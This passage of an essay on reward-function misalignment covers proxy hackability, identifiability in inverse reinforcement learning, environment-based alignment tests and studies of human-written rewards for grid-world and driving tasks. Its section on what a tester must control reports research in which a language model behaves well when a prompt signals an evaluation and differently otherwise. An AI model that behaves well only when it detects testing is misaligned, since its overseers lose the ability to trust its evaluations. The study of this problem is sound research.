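They find this proxy by gradually changing the true reward function until two policies are about to switch order, and stopping where they tie. With a true crash return of −100 and only four options (safe drive, parked, gamble and crash), the designer can raise the crash return to −90, where the gamble and the parked car tie and no pair is in the wrong order. At −50, the gamble ranks above the parked car, so the proxy is hackable. Restricting the set of policies therefore makes a suitable proxy possible,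 but other proxies can still be hackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to this result. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. If the only options were the safe drive, the gamble and the crash, their visit counts would lie on a line, because the gamble is a mixture of the other two. Any non-trivial reward function would then rank the three in that order or in reverse.

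Whether the reward function agrees with the person therefore depends on which options are compared. It agrees completely on the three driving trajectories alone, but it reverses one pair once the gamble is included and infinitely many once every mixture is included. Similarly, a reward function that ranks a dozen recorded drives exactly as a person does may still disagree with that person about the risks of a policy that produces several of them.

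Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement of unhackability "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues partly agree. Their definition counts a disagreement even if no agent would ever come across it, and even if nobody expects the policy that the proxy undervalues. They give the example of a dishwashing robot that could in theory solve climate change. Solving climate change would have a low proxy return and a high true return, but the robot is very unlikely to discover this behaviour while learning to wash dishes.

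They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns are nearly equal, or giving more weight to policies that training is likely to produce. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not always lead to reward hacking. Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, so we learn little about how dangerous a proxy is from knowing that it is hackable. The danger depends on which policies the proxy misranks and by how much.

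### Does the person care about the rest of the ranking?

A disagreement about poor behaviour is a fault only if the person has preferences among poor behaviours. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) helps to settle when this is so by separating tasks defined by a set of acceptable behaviours from tasks defined by an ordering of behaviours.

They begin with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. The usual description of the task is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. This says nothing about whether walking into the fire is worse than standing at the start for ever, although most people would think so. They therefore define three kinds of task, which a person can specify in as much detail as needed:

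- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also all be optimal.
- **An ordering of policies.** The person might name some excellent, some good and some bad policies, and remain indifferent about the rest.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** For example, the agent should get to the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty.

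Whether the driving reward function is adequate depends on which task the person has in mind. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, but a deterministic policy can also produce a gamble if, for example, the road is icy.

| What the person specifies | Is the reward function with −50 for a crash adequate? |
|---|---|
| Only the safe drive is acceptable | Yes |
| The safe drive and staying parked are acceptable, the gamble and the crash are not | No, the gamble ranks above staying parked |
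| Trajectories in the order safe drive, parked, crash | Yes |
| Policies in the order safe drive, parked, gamble, crash | No, the gamble ranks above staying parked |

If a task is defined as an ordering of policies, it includes a ranking of sub-optimal behaviour wherever the person has stated a preference. A set of acceptable policies can also include such a ranking if one of the policies is acceptable but not the best. An ordering of single trajectories covers bad outcomes but not the gamble, because the gamble is not a single trajectory. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines two of these ideas by defining a task as a set of acceptable policies together with a partial order, in which no unacceptable policy ranks above an acceptable one. The order can leave other pairs of policies unranked.

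For some tasks, there is nothing more to specify. Knox gives the example of a board game with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of winning. A person who cares only about winning has no preference between a quick defeat and a slow one. A test that required the reward function to rank them would add a preference that the person doesn't have.

A reward function may have to rank some policies above others that the person considers equally good. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions, where three of the four deterministic policies are acceptable. No reward function can make exactly those three optimal, because the fourth would then be optimal too. A reward function can still place all three above the fourth by giving one action a lower reward in both states, but then the three do not tie. Their order comes from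 the structure of the environment, so an assessment should not treat it as a mistake.

Abel and colleagues also describe a task that no Markov reward function can capture. If the state is only the agent's position on a grid, no such function can rank every policy that always moves in one direction, whichever direction that is, above all other policies. A reward function could therefore score low on agreement with the person because of how the state is defined, not because of which rewards were chosen.

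The reply that the task leaves the rest open is weaker when the person cares about more than the task describes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over outcomes and compares policies by the distributions of outcomes they produce. On this approach, anyone with a view about crash risk already ranks many sub-optimal policies, even if they didn't mention crash risk when describing the task. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that a reward function for a narrow task will almost always be hackable if it is a proxy for everything the person values.

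In the board game, little matters besides winning, so the ranking of the defeats can be left unspecified. A passenger who asks a car to drive home also hasn't said how to rank the gamble against staying parked, but they almost certainly have a preference, and that preference matters if the car cannot yet drive safely.

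## Can testing optimal behaviour in more environments close the gap?

Suppose ice covers the roads, so the car can only stay parked or set out with a 10% risk of crashing. The reward function from the driving example ranks setting out above staying parked, so setting out is now the optimal policy, although the person would leave the car parked. A tester who looks only at optimal behaviour now catches the error, because the ice has removed the safe drive and left only two options that used to be sub-optimal.

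The same method works for other pairs. In the three-action task, if a tester removes the option of driving home, the robot must choose between the corner and the wall, and the robot with the swapped rewards drives into the wall. With ten actions, a tester can learn the robot's full ranking of the actions from nine environments by removing the action it has just chosen each time. The tester can also learn how far apart the returns are by varying the crash risk. The car in the example sets out when the risk is 16% and stays parked when it is 17%, because its break-even risk is one in six.

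This is a serious reply to Muslimani and colleagues. If optimal choices in enough environments reveal the whole ranking, then defining alignment by optimal policies may be fine, and the mistake is testing in only one environment.

### What one environment leaves open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The answer is not unique, because many functions belong to the set that Ng and Russell characterised as consistent with the behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Some reward functions differ only in their units or by a constant, which is harmless. Others would lead to different choices somewhere, but the observed environment doesn't include a choice that would reveal the difference. Amin and Singh call this second kind *experimental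 unidentifiability*, and observing the agent in more environments can remove it.

One example is an agent in a grid with walls that always takes a shortest path to a cell x. Its paths don't show whether another cell, y, is worth nothing to it or just less than x. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's behaviour shows that y has some value to it, because it goes to y instead of x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

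Recorded trajectories reveal less about a reward function than a full policy does. Skalse and colleagues show that recordings of an optimal agent barely constrain the rewards in states the agent never visits. The main limit is that those rewards can't make entering the states attractive. For example, recordings of a car that never leaves the road are compatible with nearly any ranking of what might happen in the ditch.

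An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than one that always picks the best action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that get a bonus for varying their actions. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. In a task with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers, one for each action in each state. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. The missing 100 correspond to the values of the states, and for any choice of these values, some reward function explains the policy exactly.

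Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues show that the remaining reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, neither of which changes the order of policies. The agent makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot, so a tester who knows how its mistakes depend on the reward can work out the order of all policies, including the bad ones. A perfectly rational agent never makes a mistake, so its policy doesn't show how bad each mistake would be.

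In a new environment, the same actions may lead to different places, and the order can change. Cao and colleagues prove that, for this kind of noisy agent, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. In some tasks, two different discount factors are enough.

### Learning the whole reward function

Amin and Singh consider perfectly rational agents, rewards that depend only on the state, and an experimenter who can build any environment on a fixed set of states. They rescale every reward function so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has 1. If two rescaled functions still differ, the optimal behaviour for them differs in some environment.

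The proof uses a gamble like the one in the driving example. The car can remain in any of three states (home, parked or crashed), and rewards are rescaled so that home is worth 1 and a crash is worth 0. One reward function might give the parked state 0.83 and another might give it 0.95. The experimenter offers a choice between staying parked and a gamble with a 90% chance of home and a 10% chance of a crash, which is worth 0.9. An agent with the first reward function gambles, and an agent with the second stays parked.

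If two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment, one must therefore be a rescaled and shifted version of the other. In a task that never ends, two such functions rank all policies identically. For rewards of this kind, the reply is correct in principle, because optimal-policy alignment in every environment implies preference-order alignment.

Amin and Singh also show how to find the reward function quickly. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states, lets the agent stay in one or move to the other, and keeps the state it prefers for the next round. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the worst state the same way, but keeps the state the agent rejects. For every other state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that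 leads to either the best or the worst state. If the agent gambles, the next environment makes the gamble less attractive, and if it stays, the next environment makes the gamble more attractive. The experimenter runs this search for all the states at once.

The number of environments needed grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error in each rescaled reward. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, finding the best state takes about ten environments, finding the worst takes another ten, and measuring the others takes six or seven. Doubling the number of states adds only about two environments.

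### Checking it with two environments

A tester who already knows the true reward function has an easier job. For example, finding an unknown number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes six or seven comparisons, but checking that it lies between 0.94 and 0.96 takes only two. Brown and colleagues use this idea in Theorem 2, which covers every environment with the same states and the same true reward function.

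Their tester builds two environments, L and U. In both, the robot can remain in its present state for ever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The best and worst states themselves have no exit. If R(s) is the true rescaled reward of a state, the gamble's chance of reaching the best state is

- R(s) − δ in environment L, or 0 if this is negative
- R(s) + δ in environment U, or 1 if this is greater than 1.

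The robot passes if it stays in every state in L and gambles in every state in U. Staying in a state s in L shows that the robot's own rescaled reward for s is at least R(s) − δ, and gambling in a state s in U shows that this reward is at most R(s) + δ. Together, these choices also confirm that the robot agrees about which states are best and worst.

Suppose the parked car has a true rescaled reward of 0.95 and δ is 0.02. The gamble then reaches home with probability 0.93 in L and 0.97 in U. Under the reward function that gives a crash a return of −50, the parked car's rescaled reward is about 0.83, so the robot gambles in both environments. It fails in L, where it should have stayed parked.

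To guarantee a regret of at most ε, Brown and colleagues set δ = ε(1 − γ)/2. An error of at most δ at every step adds up to at most δ/(1 − γ), or ε/2, over a whole trajectory. The robot may undervalue the best policy by up to ε/2 and overvalue its own by up to ε/2, so it loses at most ε by choosing its own. With γ = 0.99, staying forever in the best state is worth 100 more than staying forever in the worst. If the tester accepts a loss of 1% of that difference, ε is 1 and δ is 0.005. Environments with a larger γ need a smaller δ for the same guarantee.

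Brown and colleagues state the theorem in terms of regret, but their bound also covers bad policies. Every policy's return under the robot's rescaled reward function is within ε/2 of its true return. The robot's reward function therefore can't rank two policies in the wrong order if their true returns differ by more than ε, even if both policies are poor. Observing only optimal behaviour in the two environments is enough to test nearly the whole ranking of policies.

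The test uses two environments however many states there are, but the work grows with the number of states because the tester has to read the robot's action in every state. With 1,000 states, the test needs 1,996 answers.

The guarantee also does not cover a robot with the same reward in every state, because the proof divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards. Such a robot could pass by luck, and Amin and Singh explicitly exclude this case because no number of environments can rule it out. A robot that fails the test may still be good enough. With δ = 0.005, a robot with an error of 0.007 in a single state fails, but its regret is at most 0.7 when the permitted regret is 1.

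### What the tester has to know and control

To set the probabilities in L and U, the tester needs the true rescaled reward of every state. For the parked car, this means knowing the crash risk at which the person would be equally happy to drive or stay parked, so someone who can only recognise good driving can't build the test. The reply therefore shows that optimal choices can reveal errors about bad outcomes, but the test still requires someone to specify how bad those outcomes are.

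The tester also needs full control over the environment. They can't give a real car an option at every junction that has a 7% chance of ending in a crash, so the test would have to take place in simulation. Brown and colleagues point out that a tester who also has the robot's reward function can compare the two reward functions directly. This is simpler, and the designer of a proxy reward can usually do it, so the two environments are mainly useful when the tester can observe the robot's behaviour but doesn't have its reward function.

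Theorem 2 doesn't need the shared linear features of the earlier tests, but it covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Knox's grid reward depends on where the agent came from, so the theorem would apply to it only if the state also recorded the previous cell.

The robot must also be rational, and the tester must be able to read its entire policy. Brown and colleagues prove that a finite sample of actions can never establish exact alignment without further assumptions, because even a robot that acts at random could answer every question correctly. A robot that makes a mistake 1% of the time would answer all 100 questions in a test correctly about 37% of the time.

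A robot that behaves differently during tests is a more serious problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if an agent can respond to signs of an evaluation, passing a finite set of behavioural tests does not identify its aims. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. Brown and colleagues rule this out by assuming a rational robot that follows the same reward function everywhere. Without that assumption, L and U would be easy to recognise as tests, because nearly every state offers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

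### When only a few environments are possible

A tester may care about only a few environments, such as a town in dry weather, in snow and with its main bridge closed. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the half-space tests for all of them, so that a robot passes only if it satisfies every inequality. This would catch the misranked gamble if parking were the best option in one of the environments, but it gives no guarantee for any other environment.

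A small change in the environment can change which behaviour is optimal. In the traffic-light example, the bonus of 1 for green and the penalty of 1 for red cancel out on average only while both colours are equally likely. If a light on the northern route home is green 90% of the time, that route gains 0.8 on average, which could make it optimal even if it is slower. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. Such a reward function can have the correct average reward for every action in one environment, but any average reward at all for each action whose outcome probabilities are different in another.

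Experiments suggest that a moderate number of well-chosen environments can still reveal a lot about a reward function. Amin and Singh tested this in a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add walls to make mazes. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the best method left an error of more than 5 in at least one cell's reward. After 25 mazes, a method that chose each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible had reduced the largest error to about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. It matched that random method's 25-maze result after only 16 mazes. These figures assume that the experimenter sees the agent's complete policy in each maze.

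Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed this assumption. They modelled an expert who makes mistakes, and showed the learner only two trajectories in each maze. The maze had three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. The learner found all three goals and most of the lava when given three specially designed mazes, but not when given three random ones. Some random mazes had no solution.

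The advantage of careful design was less clear in their simulated control tasks. They scored the learned reward functions by training fresh policies on them in new environments, using a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | One environment | Randomly chosen environments | Designed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
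| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Designed selection of environments did better than a single environment in all four tasks, but random selection had slightly higher averages than designed selection in two of them. In those two tasks, much of the benefit seems to come from using several environments, however they are chosen. The goal of these experiments was to learn an expert's reward function, so the results show how informative the behaviour was, not how often a pass-or-fail test would be right.

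Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no number of environments is enough to fully identify the reward function if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A bonus for sunshine would never affect the car's choices. It also wouldn't change how the reward function ranks policies that start in the same weather, although it could change how it ranks two recorded drives.

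For the noisy agents that Cao and colleagues study, Rolland and colleagues also give a condition that the tester can check before collecting any data. The tester combines the transition probabilities of two environments with n states into one matrix. Behaviour in the two environments identifies the reward function up to a constant only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. Two nearly identical environments may meet the condition, but then small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

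Kleine Buening and colleagues choose each environment to be the one where the current estimate of the reward function would lead to the most regret. They consider it wasteful to learn the rewards of states that no optimal policy would visit in any of the available environments. By this standard, the comparison between parking and the gamble is worth testing only if the car might someday have no better option. But this standard relies on the agent finding the best policy in each environment. Skalse and colleagues note that learning algorithms often don't guarantee this, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies.

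## Are human-written reward functions worse on low-return behaviour?

The examples so far show what can go wrong with a reward function, but not how often this happens. There is little evidence on whether human-written reward functions are less accurate about poor behaviour than good behaviour. The only direct comparison seems to be a student poster about a very small simulated world. A survey of published driving projects adds indirect evidence from a more realistic task.

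### A hungry agent in a small grid

The simulated world is called Hungry-Thirsty. Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced it in 2009. Booth, Knox and colleagues used a modified version in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* to study how experts write reward functions.

The agent moves around a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells, with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some cells. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

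The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The true return of a run is the number of these *fed steps*, so thirst matters only because it stops the agent from eating.

The reward at each step depends on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which leaves the designer four numbers to choose:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

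In the order [a, b, c, d], the true measure is [0, 0, 1, 1]. All runs have the same length, so without discounting, a designer can get the whole ranking right by choosing one low number for both hungry states and one higher number for the other two. For example, [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] gives a run with n fed steps a return of

10n − 0.5(200 − n) = 10.5n − 100,

which is the true return rescaled and shifted.

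### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US universities who had worked with reinforcement learning or studied it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the ten with the best agents would get a $10 bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the true measure, but 97% of the participants still added their own hints to the reward function.

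Booth and colleagues then worked out the optimal policy for each submitted function and compared that policy's score with the best possible score. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions led to the best score. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did.

One participant submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which is valid when the food and water are close together. In the hardest layout, its optimal policy is to stay hungry but not thirsty. The agent gets 0.5 for every step it spends that way, and it gets more reward by waiting beside the water than by walking to the food, which can be nine steps away in the 4 × 4 grid. The chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

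Most participants (83%) described choosing rewards by how good each state is in itself. They would give the highest reward to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the lowest to being both, and something in between to the other two states. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid functions.

The study also found problems with the usual way of improving a reward function, which is to train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function by such trial and error. This method can produce a function that works with one algorithm but fails with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard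 algorithms. One participant abandoned a function that gave about 28 fed steps per episode with a standard algorithm, and submitted one that gave about 0.2.

The same thing happened in simulations without participants. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed while learning from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. They compared the two rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which, if there are no ties, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Here it was 0.07, so a function's success at one discount factor barely predicted its success at the other. Training performance is therefore a poor substitute for checking how a reward function ranks behaviours.

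### Good runs and poor runs

Khandoker and colleagues checked that ranking separately for runs of different quality. Using the 4 × 4 grid with 12 random seeds, they collected 10,000 trajectories of 200 steps and sorted them into lower, middle and upper groups. They drew 50 trajectories at random from a group and ranked them once by a human-written reward function and once by an "oracle". The oracle gave both hungry states the same low value and the other two the same high value, so it agrees with the true measure. They measured each reward function's alignment on that group by Kendall's tau between the two rankings, averaged over the 12 seeds.

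The share of reward functions that were misaligned was 5% on the upper group and 78% on the lower group. Khandoker and colleagues conclude that people are worse at designing reward functions that rank low-performing trajectories correctly.

The very well-designed example, [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], scored about 1 on every group of trajectories. It had to score well because it is the true measure in different units. The poorly designed example, [−10, 0, 10, 0], gives no reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty. It had no alignment on the worst 1% of trajectories, but it also did worse on the best 1% than on wider groups.

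The rules of the grid help explain that last result. Under this function, a fed step earns 10 only if the agent has just become thirsty, which happens about one time in ten. The agent then has to walk to the water, and it loses 10 for every step on which it is both hungry and thirsty. Even in the easiest layout it loses about 30 on this walk, so a successful spell of eating usually ends in a net loss.

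### Why poor runs are easier to misrank

There is a plausible reason for the difference between the groups. Suppose a run has n fed steps and t steps on which the agent is both hungry and thirsty. If c and d are equal, its return without discounting is

200b + (d − b)n − (b − a)t.

The true return depends only on n. A designer who makes b larger than a to encourage drinking adds the last term, which also penalises thirst. Muslimani and colleagues included one such function, [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], in their 2025 study. Its returns are 40 + 0.8n − 0.25t, so roughly three hungry and thirsty steps cancel the gain from one fed step. The table applies it to four made-up runs.

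| Run | Fed steps | Hungry and thirsty steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 90 | 20 | 107 |
| Good | 75 | 40 | 90 |
| Poor | 20 | 150 | 18.5 |
| Very poor | 5 | 20 | 39 |

The function orders the two good runs correctly but the two poor runs incorrectly. An agent can't eat while it is thirsty, so a run with many fed steps can't have very many thirsty ones. A run with hardly any fed steps can have anywhere from almost no thirsty steps to almost 200. Thirst varies a lot among poor runs while the true return varies little, so a small error in how the function scores thirst can put them in the wrong order.

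*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes a wider problem of which this mistake is an example: reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Here, drinking is only a means of eating more, but the agent gets a reward for not being thirsty even when it never gets to the food. Good runs usually include both the means and the end, which hides the error.

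### How far to trust the 5% and the 78%

The poster supports this explanation but can't establish the size of the effect. It reports a student project in one toy domain and gives no threshold for calling a function misaligned, so scores of 0.9 and −0.5 might both count as misaligned despite meaning very different things. The number of functions may also have been small. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues used 31 human-written functions from Booth and colleagues' data. If the poster used the same ones, 5% would be one or two functions and 78% would be about 24.

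The statistic can also exaggerate errors among poor runs. Fed steps are whole numbers and can't go below zero, so many of the worst runs may have exactly the same true return. Suppose 45 of the 50 sampled runs have no fed steps and the other five have one, two, three, four and five. Of the 1,225 pairs, 990 are ties under the true measure. Now take a reward function that orders the remaining 235 pairs correctly but also separates the tied runs by how thirsty the agent was. With the standard correction for ties, its Kendall's tau is

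235 / √(235 × 1,225) ≈ 0.44.

This function would score poorly even though it never contradicts the true measure. It only adds preferences between runs that the true measure treats as equally bad. Someone who cares only about fed steps is no worse off when a reward function ranks one run with no fed steps above another.

Even without ties, a narrow range of returns lowers a rank correlation, because small errors can reverse the order of runs that are nearly equal in quality. This applies at both ends of the scale, and it may partly explain why the badly designed function scored lower on the best 1% than on wider groups. It could explain the difference between 5% and 78% only if the true returns were closer together in the lower group than in the upper one. That is quite possible when returns can't fall below zero, but the poster does not give the range of returns in each group.

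A fairer comparison would report how many pairs each function gets wrong at a given difference in true return, such as ten fed steps, first among poor runs and then among good ones. The function [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] still reverses a pair that differs by ten fed steps if the better run has more than 32 extra hungry and thirsty steps. Such pairs are easier to find among poor runs.

### Good rankings with the wrong best policy

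The 5% figure is surprising given that Booth and colleagues found 16 of the 30 submitted functions had the wrong optimal policy in the hardest layout. But the two studies measured different things. The poster averaged over the 12 seeds and compared good runs only with each other. A reward function can order the good runs correctly and still rank a poor run above all of them.

The function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] shows how this can happen. Suppose a run has 40 fed steps, all without thirst, and the agent is thirsty on half of its hungry steps. Its return is 40 + 80 × 0.5 − 80 × 0.05 = 76. A similar run with 30 fed steps gets about 68, so the function ranks the two correctly. An agent that waits beside the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty has no fed steps, but it is thirsty on only about one step in eleven, so its return is about 90.

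The pair that reveals this error has one good run and one very poor run, so finding it requires comparing runs between the upper and lower groups as well as within them. Testing a reward function on high-return runs is therefore weaker than testing whether it has the right optimal policy, and high alignment on the upper group doesn't show that people usually get the best behaviour right.

### Crashing or staying parked

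*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* looks at reward functions that researchers used to train driving agents. It reviews 19 publications and examines ten of them closely, mostly with help from their authors. For nine of the ten, Knox and co-authors could estimate the returns of three trajectories: a successful drive, a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked.

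All nine reward functions rank the successful drive first, and seven of them rank the crash above staying parked. One of the seven was written for a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody, but the other six were for ordinary driving.

The error usually comes from rewarding progress. In a simple example from Knox's slides, a car gets 1 for each stretch of road and −1 for a crash. A car that drives four stretches and then crashes gets a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0. The table shows estimated returns for five of the published functions.

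| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Successful drive | Break-even crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in a simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None, a crash already beats parking |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None, a crash already beats parking |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | None, a crash already beats parking |
| Junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | One crash per 0.11 km |
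| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | One crash per 1.02 km |

In the city-driving function, each metre of progress adds 1 point, total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002, and leaving the lane subtracts 2. A car that crashes after 500 metres therefore keeps almost all of its 500 points.

The last two rows are the functions that rank the crash below staying parked, as a person would. They still tolerate a great deal of risk. The junction function ranks driving above parking as long as the crash risk is below 16.5% per trip, which is almost exactly the one-in-six risk from the earlier driving example, and its trips are only about 20 metres long. The function for driving among pedestrians tolerates a risk of 3.8% on a trip of 40 metres. (The survey prints a crash return of −515.71 for this function, which leaves out part of the penalty for speed. The figure of −2,342 includes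 it and matches the survey's break-even rate.)

Knox and co-authors compared the functions with their estimate of how often drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 crash in the United States. Even under the most cautious of the nine functions, a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. To lower the acceptable crash rate to the drunk teenagers' rate of roughly one per 2,000 km, the city-driving function would need to give the crash a return of about −2 million instead of 501.

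These estimates depend on assumptions about speed, distance and the quality of a successful drive, and they leave out discounting. But they would have to change by a very large amount for most of these functions to be acceptable. The seven errors also don't depend on anyone's exact attitude to risk, because hardly anyone would choose a guaranteed crash over leaving the car parked.

Seven of the nine functions fit the poster's pattern, ranking the best behaviour correctly but putting the poor behaviour in the wrong order. The other two rank all three trajectories correctly but set the acceptable crash risk far too high. But the survey tested only one good trajectory for each function, so it doesn't show whether the functions would rank an excellent drive above a fairly good one, and there are signs that some would not. Of the 19 publications, 13 rewarded habits such as staying near the centre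 of the lane or keeping away from other vehicles. The racing agent's creators noticed that their cars missed the best line around the track because the reward function favoured the centre. The survey therefore shows that serious errors about poor behaviour are common in published work, but not that errors about good behaviour are rarer.

### Are the errors deliberate?

A designer might choose a small crash penalty on purpose, because an agent crashes often when it starts learning. With a realistic penalty, it could correctly learn not to drive at all, and would then stay parked and never improve. Knox and co-authors accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent learns.

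If the small penalty is only a training aid, the designer still needs to state the task separately. Eight of the ten closely examined publications used rewards as hints, and none explicitly separated the hints from the true reward. Someone who reads such a function as a description of good driving, or reuses it in a new project, would have no warning that its crash penalty was meant only for training.

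Designing reward functions by trial and error may explain why errors in how they rank poor behaviour survive. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and co-authors had used trial and error. A designer who watches a trained agent mainly sees behaviour that the reward function ranks highly, and corrects the function when that behaviour looks wrong. If the agent never has to choose between crashing and staying parked, nothing prompts the designer to check how the function ranks them. Knox and co-authors found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and suspect that trial and error had removed them. This would make the ranking more reliable for high-return behaviour than for low-return behaviour, but nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly.

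### The missing measurements

The natural next step would be to repeat the poster's comparison with more tasks and a stated threshold. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, a 2024 workshop paper by Muslimani and colleagues, aims to measure how common and how severe misalignment is in human-designed reward functions. Its abstract gives no figures, so it can't confirm the poster's percentages. Their 2025 paper samples low-, medium- and high-return trajectories but combines them into one score.

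No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the accuracy of reward functions separately by quality of behaviour. Recent work on learned reward functions also uses a single score. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares several learning methods on the trajectories that agents produced during training. Its own method has an alignment score of 0.60 on a simulated cheetah running task. Without ties, this would mean that about a fifth of the pairs of trajectories are in the wrong order. Those pairs could all be early, clumsy attempts or could include the fastest runs.

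*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) studies reward functions written by a language model and ones learned from preferences, on pandemic regulation, insulin dosing and highway driving tasks. Giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better alignment than giving it no description of the reward, so replacing the human designer with a language model doesn't remove the problem. The paper measures alignment on 500 trajectories saved at different stages of training, which probably include both poor early behaviour and skilful later behaviour. Scoring those two kinds separately would be a simple way to repeat the poster's test on harder tasks.

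*AIR* (2025), a study of language models, divides pairs of answers by the quality of the better answer and trains models on each group. Models trained on the high-quality pairs scored 9.35 points higher overall than models trained on the low-quality pairs. This shows which pairs were more useful as training data, but it doesn't show whether a reward function is more accurate on one group than the other.

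## When does misalignment on sub-optimal behaviour change what an agent does?

If the car can always drive home safely, it never has to choose between a risky drive and staying parked, so ranking the risky drive higher does no harm. But suppose its cameras are so poor that no amount of training can get its crash risk below 10%. Under the example reward function, driving at that risk has an expected return of 4 and staying parked has 0, so the car drives even though the person would want it parked.

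The reward function still ranks a safe drive highest, as the person does. A safe drive is possible on these roads, but only for a car with better cameras than this one. A tester who works out the optimal policy for these roads would therefore find nothing wrong. On the icy roads, nobody could drive safely, so the optimal policy revealed the error.

The error affects only cars within a certain range of skill. With a crash return of −50, driving beats parking at any crash risk below about 16.7%. Suppose the person accepts a risk of at most 1%, which corresponds to a crash return of −990. A car that can get its risk down to 0.5% should drive under either reward function, and one that can't get below 20% should stay parked under either. A car whose lowest achievable risk is between 1% and about 16.7% drives when the person would want it parked. At 10%, each trip has an expected return of −90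 under the person's reward function, compared with 0 for parking.

A tester could fix optimal-policy alignment by checking the best policy that this car can learn. But the tester would need to know the car's limits in advance and repeat the test whenever a new camera or longer training changed them.

### Mistakes during learning

An agent that eventually learns to drive perfectly follows worse policies while it is learning. These policies hurt nobody if the agent learns in a simulator and the developer releases only the final version, but in online reinforcement learning the agent follows them while driving real passengers.

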